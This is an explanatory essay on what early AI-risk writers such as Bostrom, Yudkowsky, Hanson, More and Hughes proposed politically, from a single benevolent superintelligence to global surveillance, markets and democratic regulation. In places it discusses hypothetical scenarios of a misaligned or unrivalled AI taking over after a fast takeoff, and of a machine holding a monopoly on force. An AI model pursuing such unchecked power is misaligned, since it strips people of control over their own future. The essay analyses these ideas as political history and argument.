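# What early AI risk thinkers proposed politically, from world government to free markets

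## Who the early AI risk thinkers were and why their politics matter

The early AI risk thinkers were a small group of writers who argued, between about 1990 and 2019, that machines more intelligent than people could end human civilisation or transform it. Most of them met through transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. They also wrote about politics, because such machines raise the question of who should control them, and their answers differed widely. Some wanted a single benevolent machine to look after everyone. Others wanted world governance strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, trusted competition under property law, or looked to elected governments to regulate or ban the technology.

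These ideas matter because they spread beyond the internet mailing lists where they started. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, a study of transhumanist political thought, Bell and Taillandier (2024) report that philanthropists drew on the work of one of these writers, Nick Bostrom, when they put more than $300 million into AI safety after 2015, and that the same arguments reached government policy. The field that grew out of this circle also supplied staff to the companies now building advanced AI. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 writes in *What just happened?* that safety-minded researchers helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push ahead "under the banner of safety".

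### The people and their institutions

The first institution was a magazine called *Extropy*. Max More, a British philosopher studying in Los Angeles, and a fellow student who wrote as T. O. Morrow published it in the late summer of 1988, printing fifty copies according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). The title was their word for the opposite of entropy, and their readers became the Extropians. The mailing list started in 1991, according to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a document for prospective members. More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992.

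The mailing list turned out to matter more than the magazine. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that the quality of such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but that their best discussions of future technology were well ahead of printed books and journals. The notable members named by Wikipedia, as quoted in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, include Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, whose political proposals have very little in common.

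The Extropians' own politics are fairly clear. In his advertisement, Max More promised the magazine's readers articles on how to abolish income tax and on how free markets and voluntary associations might take over "the useful functions of government". Goertzel described the vast majority of Extropians as radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or almost all government. He was writing as a critic, but nothing in More's advertisement contradicts him.

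Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the London School of Economics, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 with the British philosopher David Pearce. Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, told the Extropians' mailing list that the association would make transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline" and publicise the risks of new technologies as well as the benefits. Its founding declaration backed no party or platform. In its 1999 FAQ, the association addressed the worry that only the rich and powerful would gain from new technology. Unlike the Extropian manifestos of the early 1990s, it said that a society could tax and redistribute if it found the resulting inequality unacceptable.

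Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who had left school early, was more interested in building the machine. In September 1999 he asked the Extropians' mailing list how organisations like theirs had found their founders, volunteers and first money (Yudkowsky 1999, *History of ExI and Foresight?*). A year later Goertzel reported that discussions on Yudkowsky's own mailing list had led to the Singularity Institute. The institute aimed to build "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that can rewrite its own code to make itself steadily smarter. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

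Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, and Bostrom directed it until it closed in 2024. It gave the study of AI risk a place in academia, and Bell and Taillandier note that it drew extensive funding from the technology industry.

Hanson, an American economist, came to the list with ideas about betting markets and about minds copied into computers. The Observer's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) described him as "chief among the thinkers" in the Extropians' magazine. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had a few intellectual exchanges with leading Extropians but knew only one of them well, the computer scientist Sasha Chislenko. He disliked their creed. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, wanted a social-democratic transhumanism, with governments that test new technologies for safety and spread the benefits. People with Hughes's politics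 later called themselves technoprogressives. Bill Joy, chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was outside the movement. He argued in 2000 for a worldwide halt to research on technologies that can copy themselves.

The period has a natural end around 2015, when OpenAI was founded, a large charitable foundation began to fund research, and attention moved from first principles to the AI systems that companies were training. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" came out in 2019, but it belongs with the older material. Bell and Taillandier connect it to his 2002 paper on existential risks and to a short 2005 essay on world order. The concern in all three is that a world of competing states may be unable to protect itself from its own inventions.

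### The vocabulary

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Yudkowsky's early term for the solution was *Friendly AI*, a superintelligence built so that its goals are good for humanity. The separate danger of *power concentration* here means that a few people, firms or governments use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, which can happen even when the AI does exactly what its owners want. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar 2025) gauges how far the world is from this by share of output. No country today earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns even 1 per cent.

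Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government would be one example, and a superintelligent machine without rivals would be another. A singleton can be kind or cruel, elected or self-appointed. In a *multipolar world*, many independent powers coexist and none can impose its will on all the others. The present world is multipolar, and Hanson expected the future to be multipolar too, though with very different inhabitants.

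These writers disagree largely about how one sort of world might become the other. In a *local takeoff*, one project's AI improves so fast that the project surpasses the rest of the world. Someone who expects this will care most about that AI's goals, because nobody will be able to correct it afterwards. Someone who instead expects AI ability to grow gradually across thousands of firms will think more about contracts, wages, courts and bargaining. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2008, and their political differences come at least as much from this disagreement as from their views about the state.

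The inhabitants of the world Hanson describes are *ems*, working software copies of particular human brains. Bostrom's 2005 history describes how technicians might make one. They would scan a brain in great detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and examining the slices under microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, combine it with computer models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. If that worked, the software would have the original person's memory and personality, and its owner could make as many copies as the hardware allowed.

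*Anarcho-capitalism* is the view that private firms and contracts should replace the state entirely, including police and courts. It goes further than ordinary libertarianism, and further than minarchism, which would keep a small state for limited policing and managing the currency. Bell and Taillandier find that most Extropians were anarcho-capitalists and some were minarchists.

### The claim under test

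According to one account of this history, the founders were libertarians, so they worried about misaligned machines and neglected the people and firms who would own them. This account is common enough to deserve a proper test.

Several critics have argued something close to this. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose essay Salon (2017) summarised, thought that technology executives feared a machine that grows exponentially and destroys its competitors because every startup would like to do the same. In his view, corporations already are the machines without insight that people like Elon Musk warn about. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that a resemblance cannot show that the feared thing will never exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes that there will never be fusion power. That seems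 right as an answer to anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, but it does not address the possibility that people overlook a danger that looks too much like their own business. However, Chiang was writing about billionaires, including Musk and Bill Gates, and an argument about what they prefer not to notice tells us little about a philosopher or a self-taught programmer posting to a mailing list in 1999.

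Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's paper, presented on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the race to build human-level AI to a broader group of seven movements, including transhumanism and extropianism, whose initials form the acronym. Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative. It is of little use for distinguishing political views, since it covers both More, who wanted the state gone, and Hughes, who wanted it to regulate and redistribute.

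The charge of neglect also comes from inside the field. *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI researcher, criticises the alignment community's "unwillingness to directly challenge power structures", and above all its long silence about the AI companies. It attributes this to people's fear of criticising the powerful in public and their excessive readiness to assume good faith, rather than to libertarianism. The usual explanation may therefore be wrong even if the neglect is real.

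There is another problem with the claim that libertarianism produced the worry. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, wrote that the Extropians mostly dismissed talk of technological catastrophe, treating it as easy to remedy or a risk worth running, while the politically mixed World Transhumanist Association included the possibility of extinction in its founding declaration. Hughes was campaigning against the libertarians at the time and may have been too harsh on them. But if he was even roughly right, the most libertarian people in the circle were among the least worried, which is odd if the claim is true.

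The word "libertarian" causes part of the confusion. People who call a writer libertarian may be describing the writer's political identity, funders, or recommendations, and among early AI risk thinkers these three often differ politically.

The early thinkers' political identities are an imperfect guide to what they proposed. Yudkowsky held libertarian views in 2000. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky traced them to his parents, who had lovingly tried to manage his life and had done harm because they did not understand him, and he believed that governments fail their citizens in the same way. Yet he was working on a superintelligence that would act for the whole of humanity. Identities also changed, as when More replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" in his list of Extropian principles in 2000 and said that an Extropian need not be a libertarian. Scholars can also get the labels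 wrong. Bell and Taillandier attribute to "libertarian transhumanists" the complaint that Bostrom's superintelligence is a kind of "AI vanguardism", but they cite only Goertzel for it, and he had written in 2000 that he thought the libertarian case for abolishing government was wrong.

The libertarian investor Peter Thiel gave money to the Singularity Institute, but a donation is mainly evidence about the donor. It might suggest what the recipients thought it prudent not to say, but finding out what they proposed requires reading their proposals.

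### Prescriptions, forecasts and conditional arguments

Reading these thinkers takes some care because much of their work makes no recommendations. A *prescription* is a claim about what people ought to do. A *forecast* is a claim about what will probably happen, whether or not the writer welcomes it. A *conditional analysis* is a claim that if A, then B, which a writer can defend without believing A or wanting B.

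Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is mainly a forecast. He takes ems as given and uses standard economics and other social science to predict how they would live, including their wages and cities. Readers who find that society repellent disagree with Hanson only if they also think the forecast is wrong. Bostrom's 2019 paper is mainly a conditional argument. He argues that if some future invention lets small groups cause mass destruction, a world policed and governed as loosely as ours will not survive it. He thinks only much stronger global governance would help, together with *preventive policing*, which means stopping individuals before they commit a catastrophic act, with near-perfect reliability. A reader can accept every step of this argument and still judge the remedy worse than the risk.

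Commentators do not always distinguish between defining a political arrangement and wanting it. Bell and Taillandier write of Bostrom's "vision of a singleton", but a singleton is first of all a concept, and someone can define it without wanting one to exist. They may well be right about his sympathies, but the evidence has to come from passages where he recommends something.

Predicting that people will lose all influence over their future, and then proposing nothing, is also a political position of a sort. In 1993 the critic Mark Dery asked Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom the Extropians revered, what intelligent robots would do to society. Moravec replied that the social consequences were "largely irrelevant", because humans would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel, who recounts the exchange, allowed that Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

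With those cautions, the proposals fall into four positions. Each is listed with the writers closest to it, though Hanson and Bostrom fit loosely, for the reasons just given.

| Position | Who decides | What enforces the rules | What is most feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single benevolent superintelligence (Yudkowsky) | A Friendly AI, acting on the goals its builders gave it | The machine's own superiority over any rival | A misaligned superintelligence after a local takeoff |
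| Global governance and preventive surveillance (Bostrom) | States acting together, or a singleton | Surveillance, preventive policing and binding international agreements | An invention that lets a few people, or rival states, destroy civilisation |
| Competing minds under markets and law (Hanson, More in the 1990s) | Individuals, firms and ems, by trade and contract | Property law, private contracts and competition | A central power that can halt competition and change |
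| Democratic regulation or a ban (Hughes, Joy) | Voters and elected governments | Public regulators, taxation and, for Joy, a worldwide halt to research | For Hughes, benefits kept by a wealthy elite; for Joy, machines that copy themselves beyond control |

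## The case for a single benevolent superintelligence

Some early AI risk thinkers believed that a world of independent powers would end badly even if most of them meant well, and that only a single decision-maker could prevent this. Bostrom gave most of the arguments for this view, while Yudkowsky tried to work out what kind of machine the decision-maker should be.

### What a singleton could do

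In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

Many arrangements would count as a singleton. Bostrom's list includes world governments, machines, and a copied human mind enhanced until it dominates everyone else. He also counted a moral code, if it told its followers to favour one another and they could detect cheats, because it would then be in holdouts' interest to join. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, and a machine might enforce a few background conditions so quietly that people hardly noticed it.

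All of these could solve coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and everyone regrets the result. Bostrom named four that might matter for the long-term future:

- Rival powers may be unable to stop an arms race in weapons that could kill everyone.
- Colonists may race one another across space and burn up most of what they find there.
- One state, group or person may gain a decisive technological lead, then harm everybody else or seize enormous amounts of resources.
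- Evolution among future minds may favour types of life that nobody today would want.

In 2005, Bostrom's short list of dangers included a group with a decisive lead, which is a form of power concentration. His remedy, a singleton, is awkward because, as he noted, the privileged group might itself become the singleton. The remedy therefore works only if a fairer singleton is already in place.

He acknowledged that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, where a bad state ruins only one country. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might also last for ever. A singleton would end the ways in which states correct one another. At present, a badly run country loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, better techniques arrive from abroad, and its reformers can point to somewhere that works. A singleton might also bring extra layers of bureaucracy, and trying to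 create one by force could start a terrible war.

Bostrom gave reasons for favouring a singleton "of a good type" without recommending one. The opinion he offered as his own was a forecast that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, which he thought "more likely true than not". He based this partly on history, in which people have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. That trend is weaker than it looks, since several empires broke up in the twentieth century, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 largely because the world now has more sovereign states. Bostrom also argued that better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, although cryptography might make it harder, and that a project with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up. He added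 that a catastrophe might persuade people that they need a singleton, as the two world wars persuaded them to found the League of Nations and the United Nations.

### The race to the stars

Hanson (1998) had worked out the colonisation problem some years earlier, for a different purpose. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he asked whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our part of space and still left the quiet sky that astronomers see, full of apparently unused matter.

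In his model, stars are oases in nearly empty space. A "seed" lands at one, grows into a colony, and after a while launches more seeds towards more distant stars. Colonies have different values and choose their own strategies. Nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied stars, so whoever reaches a star first keeps it. It is hard to see how anyone could police claims among travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

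Suppose that most colonies want to stay and build something lasting, and a few want only to move on. Those few reach the next stars first, and their descendants, who mostly share their preferences, reach the stars after that. Eventually only those who can sustain the highest average speed are left at the frontier, whatever the first colonists wanted. When Hanson announced the paper to the Extropians' mailing list in March 1998, he called this a selection effect.

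Let *x* be the distance from one colony to the next, *T* the time between their foundings, and *G* the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip. The frontier advances at speed *x*/*T*. The line dies out if *G* is below 1. If *G* is above 1, the colonists can advance faster by launching sooner or aiming further, though fewer seeds will survive. Selection therefore favours the strategy with the largest *x*/*T* for which *G* is still at least 1. Under that strategy *G* is exactly 1, so a frontier colony that launches a thousand seeds loses 999 of them on average.

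This also explains why the race is so wasteful. If a plain seed has one chance in a trillion of surviving the trip, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has one chance in a million, so it is worth a million plain ones. Colonists at the front would put nearly all their resources into launching and hardening seeds. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind would hurry after the others rather than stay to build "stable long-lasting civilizations".

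Bostrom cited this model as a prediction of what will happen without a singleton, which goes further than Hanson did. Hanson assumed that nobody enforces property rights in empty stars, and he left property rights and other kinds of coordination among colonies to future research. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Still, a body that could enforce property rights across a galaxy would have at least one of Bostrom's two powers, so the two positions may be close.

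A weaker point in Hanson's model is its assumption of short hops between stars, which gives selection the many generations it needs. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, considers settlers who instead travel very long distances using limited resources. It suggests that with so few generations, competition might lead them to quite different strategies. If so, the first settlers' values could survive much longer than Hanson's model implies.

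### Competition against leisure and consciousness

Bostrom (2004) reached a similar conclusion by considering evolution on Earth. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he attacked what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep moving in good directions because it has done so up to now. He described two ways evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent things while eliminating everything people care about.

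In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, people upload their minds and become ems, and engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind that do arithmetic, handle language or make decisions. An em who rents a specialist module for each task outperforms one who insists on doing everything personally, whom Bostrom compared to a hobbyist growing vegetables. Over time, minds assembled from these modules take over, and perhaps none of them is conscious. That society could be far richer and cleverer than ours with nobody in it to benefit. In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious, but they have given up humour, love, games and art for non-stop drudgery.

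These outcomes sound far-fetched because people today live under unusual conditions. Evolution shaped human desires for circumstances that no longer exist, so very few men donate constantly to sperm banks, as a man who wanted as many children as possible would. Human children also take a long time to grow up. For both reasons, the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. But a copied em is an adult immediately, and Bostrom thought an em population might double within days. If nothing limited copying, incomes would fall towards subsistence, and an em that spent time idle could afford fewer copies of itself.

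Suppose half of 1,024 ems take time off to play, while the others spend those hours earning money for more copies. The players' share of the population then halves each generation. The players' fate depends on whether the total population can grow.

| Generation | Players' share | Players left if the total stays at 1,024 | Players left if the total doubles each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 512 | 512 of 1,024 |
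| 1 | 25% | 256 | 512 of 2,048 |
| 3 | 6.25% | 64 | 512 of 8,192 |
| 6 | 0.78% | 8 | 512 of 65,536 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1 | 512 of 524,288 |

If a generation lasts one week, this takes about two months. If the total population is fixed, only one player remains. If it grows, the number of players stays the same and nobody has taken anything from them, but their share of the population falls from half to less than a thousandth. Bostrom distinguished these two ways of being outcompeted and considered both disastrous, because the resources that go to the workers could have supported better lives. Even a small reproductive disadvantage is enough. If playing reduced an em's copies by only 1 per cent each generation, the ratio of players to workers would still halve about every 69 generations.

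Bostrom doubted that play would survive as a way of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Most such displays in nature help animals attract mates, and ems would not reproduce sexually. An auditing firm could also certify an em's abilities using fewer resources than the em would need to advertise them by writing poetry. And many extravagant displays, such as military bravado, are not worth saving.

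He saw little hope of preventing the hard workers from appearing. Some people alive now would gladly give up leisure to multiply, and preventing any new type from ever emerging might require a static society that bans experiment. Alternatively, a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy things until both types reproduced equally fast, and the players in the example would then keep their half. Markets alone probably would not achieve this. The more productive types might steal from the others or bend the law in their favour, the players' values might drift, and everyone who wanted play to survive would have a reason to let someone else pay for it.

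Only a singleton, an authority without rivals, could keep such a tax indefinitely. A country that taxed its most productive inhabitants would fall behind countries that did not, so the competition it had suppressed among its citizens would return among states. Some governments might abandon the tax early because they could see themselves losing. Bostrom thought a singleton could govern even distant colonies if it gave every coloniser a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. If this could be made to work, it would also answer Hanson's doubt about policing claims in space.

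The logic seems sound, but Bostrom rightly hedged it heavily. He did not know whether the bad outcome was the default. Even if it was, and only a singleton could prevent it, he thought that what to promote now was a separate question, since an oppressive regime might become global and permanent. He also saw how some of the players might survive without anyone planning a singleton. In a general war, they could bargain for a place in the winning coalition, and if advanced minds can bind themselves permanently, their allies could never betray them. That coalition would also be a singleton, but it would have formed through war.

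### The Sysop

Under either argument, the authority could be a human institution, perhaps a world federation with the power to tax. Yudkowsky expected a machine to gain that authority first, and he thought it could be more trustworthy than any human government.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) predicted that a Friendly AI would probably set up "one underlying operating system for the Solar System" once it became far more intelligent than people. He called this operating system the Sysop, short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. He began his argument by asking what keeps the peace in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in self-governing communities called polises.

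If a polis can make itself impregnable, its rulers can create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside can stop them. Yudkowsky called this the "hell polis" problem. He also saw a danger in every new superintelligence founding its own polis. Most may be harmless, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor and destroy everyone who is not already behind strong defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, for instance, the chance of at least one among the first hundred would be about 63 per cent.

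The Sysop would solve both problems while enforcing very little. Yudkowsky wrote, "Omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at another person's house, to use his example, the attempt would fail, like an illegal operation on a computer. The Sysop would also stop anyone from creating a mind in order to abuse it. Otherwise communities could live as they pleased, including by staying on Earth with twentieth-century technology.

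Yudkowsky also sketched rules for property. Each of the six billion people then alive would receive an equal share of the Solar System, however much money they had before, and the Sysop would keep track of ownership from then on. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen might first have to give that citizen enough matter, energy and computing power to live on. Yudkowsky meant this rule to stop people from making so many copies of themselves that they became poor, a danger that also worried Bostrom.

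The most powerful government imaginable could have a largely libertarian code of law, with secure property, a ban on coercion and little else. Centralisation and libertarianism are compatible here because the first is about who can enforce the rules and the second is mainly about which rules anyone should enforce. The proposal still differs greatly from the politics of the Extropians' magazine. Anarcho-capitalists object even to the state's monopoly on force, and the Sysop's would be more complete than any state's in history. They don't propose an equal division of the Solar System either. That idea is closer to what political philosophers call left-libertarianism, which combines strong individual rights with an equal claim to natural resources.

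Yudkowsky was willing to trust a machine with so much power because he thought humans had evolved a tendency to abuse power, which a designed mind need not share. That is plausible, but a machine with no desire to dominate could still be misaligned. Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to impose the Sysop. The AI would have to work out for itself whether the arrangement was a good idea, and if it found that no single entity could be trusted with power, it would choose many independent civilisations instead.

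His views on the politics of his own day were closer to the Extropians'. He opposed giving Congress or a board of eminent scientists authority over AI research, because he expected them to enforce whatever guidelines sounded most plausible to people who did not understand the problem. He preferred to count on the brightest researchers to have the most advanced projects. He thought that if governments outlawed the research, the leading project would be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state.

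### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky's next design dealt with what goals the machine should have. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but not help him. Yudkowsky used *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better.

His proposal applies this to everyone. The AI would model human minds and estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Three quantities would make it cautious:

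- *Spread* measures how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is.
- *Muddle* measures how far the wish contradicts itself.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

The AI would weigh preferences by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. It would also need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from one. By the final version of the essay, Yudkowsky had demoted these rules to options that humanity might choose for itself later.

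That change reflects his view of the design as an *initial dynamic*, his term for a procedure for asking humanity what should come next. The answer might be a legislature, a constitution or a different kind of AI. If people's extrapolated wishes were against having such a machine at all, it would shut itself down.

Yudkowsky rejected the alternative of giving every individual their own wish as a starting point, because it cannot be undone. A collective process can later decide to hand everything over to individuals, but a world of separate wishes has no way to revise the rules about how those wishes interact or who counts as an individual. He gave the example of a six-month-old, who has no wish to become an adult human, so a machine that took the infant's wishes literally might turn it into something else.

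In the essay, Yudkowsky also describes a change in his politics. He had been what he called a "protected memory" libertarian, someone who rules out even the slightest effect on another person without consent, but he was no longer sure. When a libertarian correspondent protested that libertarianism means not imposing your will on others, Yudkowsky urged him to go one step further and say, "I won't impose my libertarianism on humankind." For the same reason, he refused to build in a bill of rights, saying that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

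He guessed that humanity would add its own bill of rights, and he hoped it would choose a few background rules, simple enough for everyone to learn, instead of having a machine manage individual lives. An all-powerful machine could enforce a minimal set of individual rights, but he admitted that the design guarantees neither the rights nor the background rules. If 80 per cent of people were selfish at heart, they might vote to let anyone create and torture minds on their own computers, or to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. The safeguard he considered was a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no.

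Yudkowsky accepted that risk partly because he wanted rival groups to have nothing to fight over. He imagined programmers from al-Qaeda building a superintelligence, and asked what advice he and they would give each other. Neither side would agree to install the other's morality, but both might agree that a programmer should distrust his present opinions and include all of humanity. This clever argument works only on people who already suspect they might be wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, presents it as a goal for someone "extremely confident" of being able to align a very advanced AI with complicated targets, which rules out most projects.

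### A singleton without a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky thought a local takeoff would produce a singleton, and he also objected to a future without one. In *Singletons Rule OK*, a reply to Hanson during their 2008 debate, he called that future "obviously abhorrent" (Yudkowsky, 2008).

He used Hanson's own work to explain why. If many independent agents can attack one another, they will spend huge amounts on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights for dividing up the universe, they will race to burn the cosmic commons, and most of their descendants will be little more than machines for seizing resources. Space that could have held "happy, safe agents having complex fun" will be wasted.

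Yudkowsky's other reason was moral. He argued that any future that prevents slavery or child abuse must be able to stop people from doing certain things with their computers. Otherwise the software descendant of a serial killer could own a star, use its energy to run a septillion captive minds, and hold off every rescuer. Yudkowsky wanted such things never to happen anywhere, and he thought this required the whole future to share certain properties.

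This shows that some rules have to apply everywhere, but not quite that one agency has to enforce them. Neighbours who shared a code might police each other, provided they could find out what was happening inside a distant computer. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he concluded that any satisfactory outcome needs, "if not a singleton", then at least stable global properties that prevent the worst. But a universal, self-enforcing code would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

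He also had a plan for a world in which no mind can improve itself fast enough to take over. Ems could set up what he called a constitutional operating system, where a majority vote would control the "root account", which can override all other accounts. This is much closer to a world government than to the Sysop, and it suggests that he cared more about having universal rules than about having a machine enforce them. Hanson answered that it was not obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose what kind they got, but he was wary of the total war it might take to create one.

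### Who would have to cooperate

People who wanted a singleton still needed a way to get a good one. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for reducing the danger from AI by how many people would have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy, such as one that depends on nobody anywhere building a dangerous AI, fails if even a small group defects, and he thought such plans unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations, and can succeed with decades of effort and some luck. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a specific task.

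Which of these strategies makes sense depends on what the first powerful AI could do. If it could not cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a hostile minority, a majoritarian strategy would be enough. Most researchers do not want to build a hostile AI, and they would learn from one another's successes. Legislation could require them to report publicly how they were making their systems Friendly, or penalise those whose systems did damage. It would not prevent every mistake, but the strategy would still work as long as most AIs were Friendly.

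Yudkowsky also described an easier case, in which human institutions could reliably tell Friendly AIs from the rest, give power to the Friendly ones, and take it back if necessary. One success in building a Friendly AI might then be enough to hold off any number of hostile machines.

Yudkowsky worried that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement might be able to wipe out humanity if it was hostile, or to prevent any hostile AI from arising if it was Friendly. A law that most researchers obeyed would give little protection, because one who disobeyed it might finish first. Safety would depend on a well-prepared team getting there before anyone careless. Yudkowsky considered this hard but realistic, since raising a hundred million dollars is much easier than pushing through global political change. On that view, a small private institute could plan for the whole species without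 first winning anyone's vote, but this did not settle who would control the builders. He later lost confidence in the plan and called for an international treaty.

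## The case for global governance and preventive surveillance

A benevolent superintelligence cannot protect people until someone builds it, and other dangers might arrive first. Several of the same writers therefore considered how human institutions, or a machine with much more limited powers, might restrain everyone in the meantime. Bostrom worked on this case for almost two decades.

### Force against holdouts

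In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) discussed disasters that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People cannot learn to avoid such disasters by trial and error, because they would not get a second chance. Most countries could not prevent them alone. Even if a majority banned a dangerous technology, the others could still develop it, and any country might prefer to let its neighbours pay for safety.

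Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology. Suppose a leading laboratory builds a general assembler, a device that can make many kinds of object atom by atom. Suppose too that tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere are much easier to build than any defence against them, that plans for them are already on the internet, and that other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Sooner or later a hostile state, a hate group or a lone psychopath would release such a machine. He thought the only option would be to stop the assembler from spreading until defences were ready.

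He hoped that most countries would accept regulation and thorough monitoring. Those that refused would face persuasion, then threats, and finally force. He wrote that in such an extreme case the need to save humankind overrides the usual rule against violating national sovereignty, and that acting is "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". He argued that a government that developed the technology without adequate regulation would be committing an act of aggression, even if it had attacked nobody. He added that the intervention should do no more than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would be little to blame for their leaders' actions.

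Although the situation is hypothetical, Bostrom wanted people in democracies to accept the principle in advance. Otherwise, he thought, their governments would struggle to act before the danger had been demonstrated, and the demonstration might kill everyone. He also wanted security policy to move gradually from national strength towards an international system that could prevent arms races. He counted surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, since it makes regulation easier to enforce.

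The weakness of the proposal is that the powerful country or coalition would decide for itself whether its action was justified. Real emergencies are unlikely to be as clear as the one Bostrom described. The year after the paper came out, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, extended the argument from one technology to invention in general. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided drawing one by luck rather than by careful policy.

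To show what one might look like, Bostrom changed a single fact about physics. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom imagined that a battery, some metal and some glass were enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed every physics department, the excluded students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. After the first few cities were destroyed, the authorities might have tried to confiscate all glass. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police execute anyone they find with forbidden materials.

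The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom called the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
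- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Plenty of them act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defined devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because he was asking what might justify drastic remedies, and many people who distrust surveillance would accept more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. He thought it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

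Bostrom distinguished four ways in which a world could be vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | His example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups get an easy means of mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive force | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first escapes almost unharmed | Global governance |
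| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to a disaster | A climate so sensitive that the planet warms by 15 or 20°C | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that responsible people overlook | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | More caution, to a limited extent |

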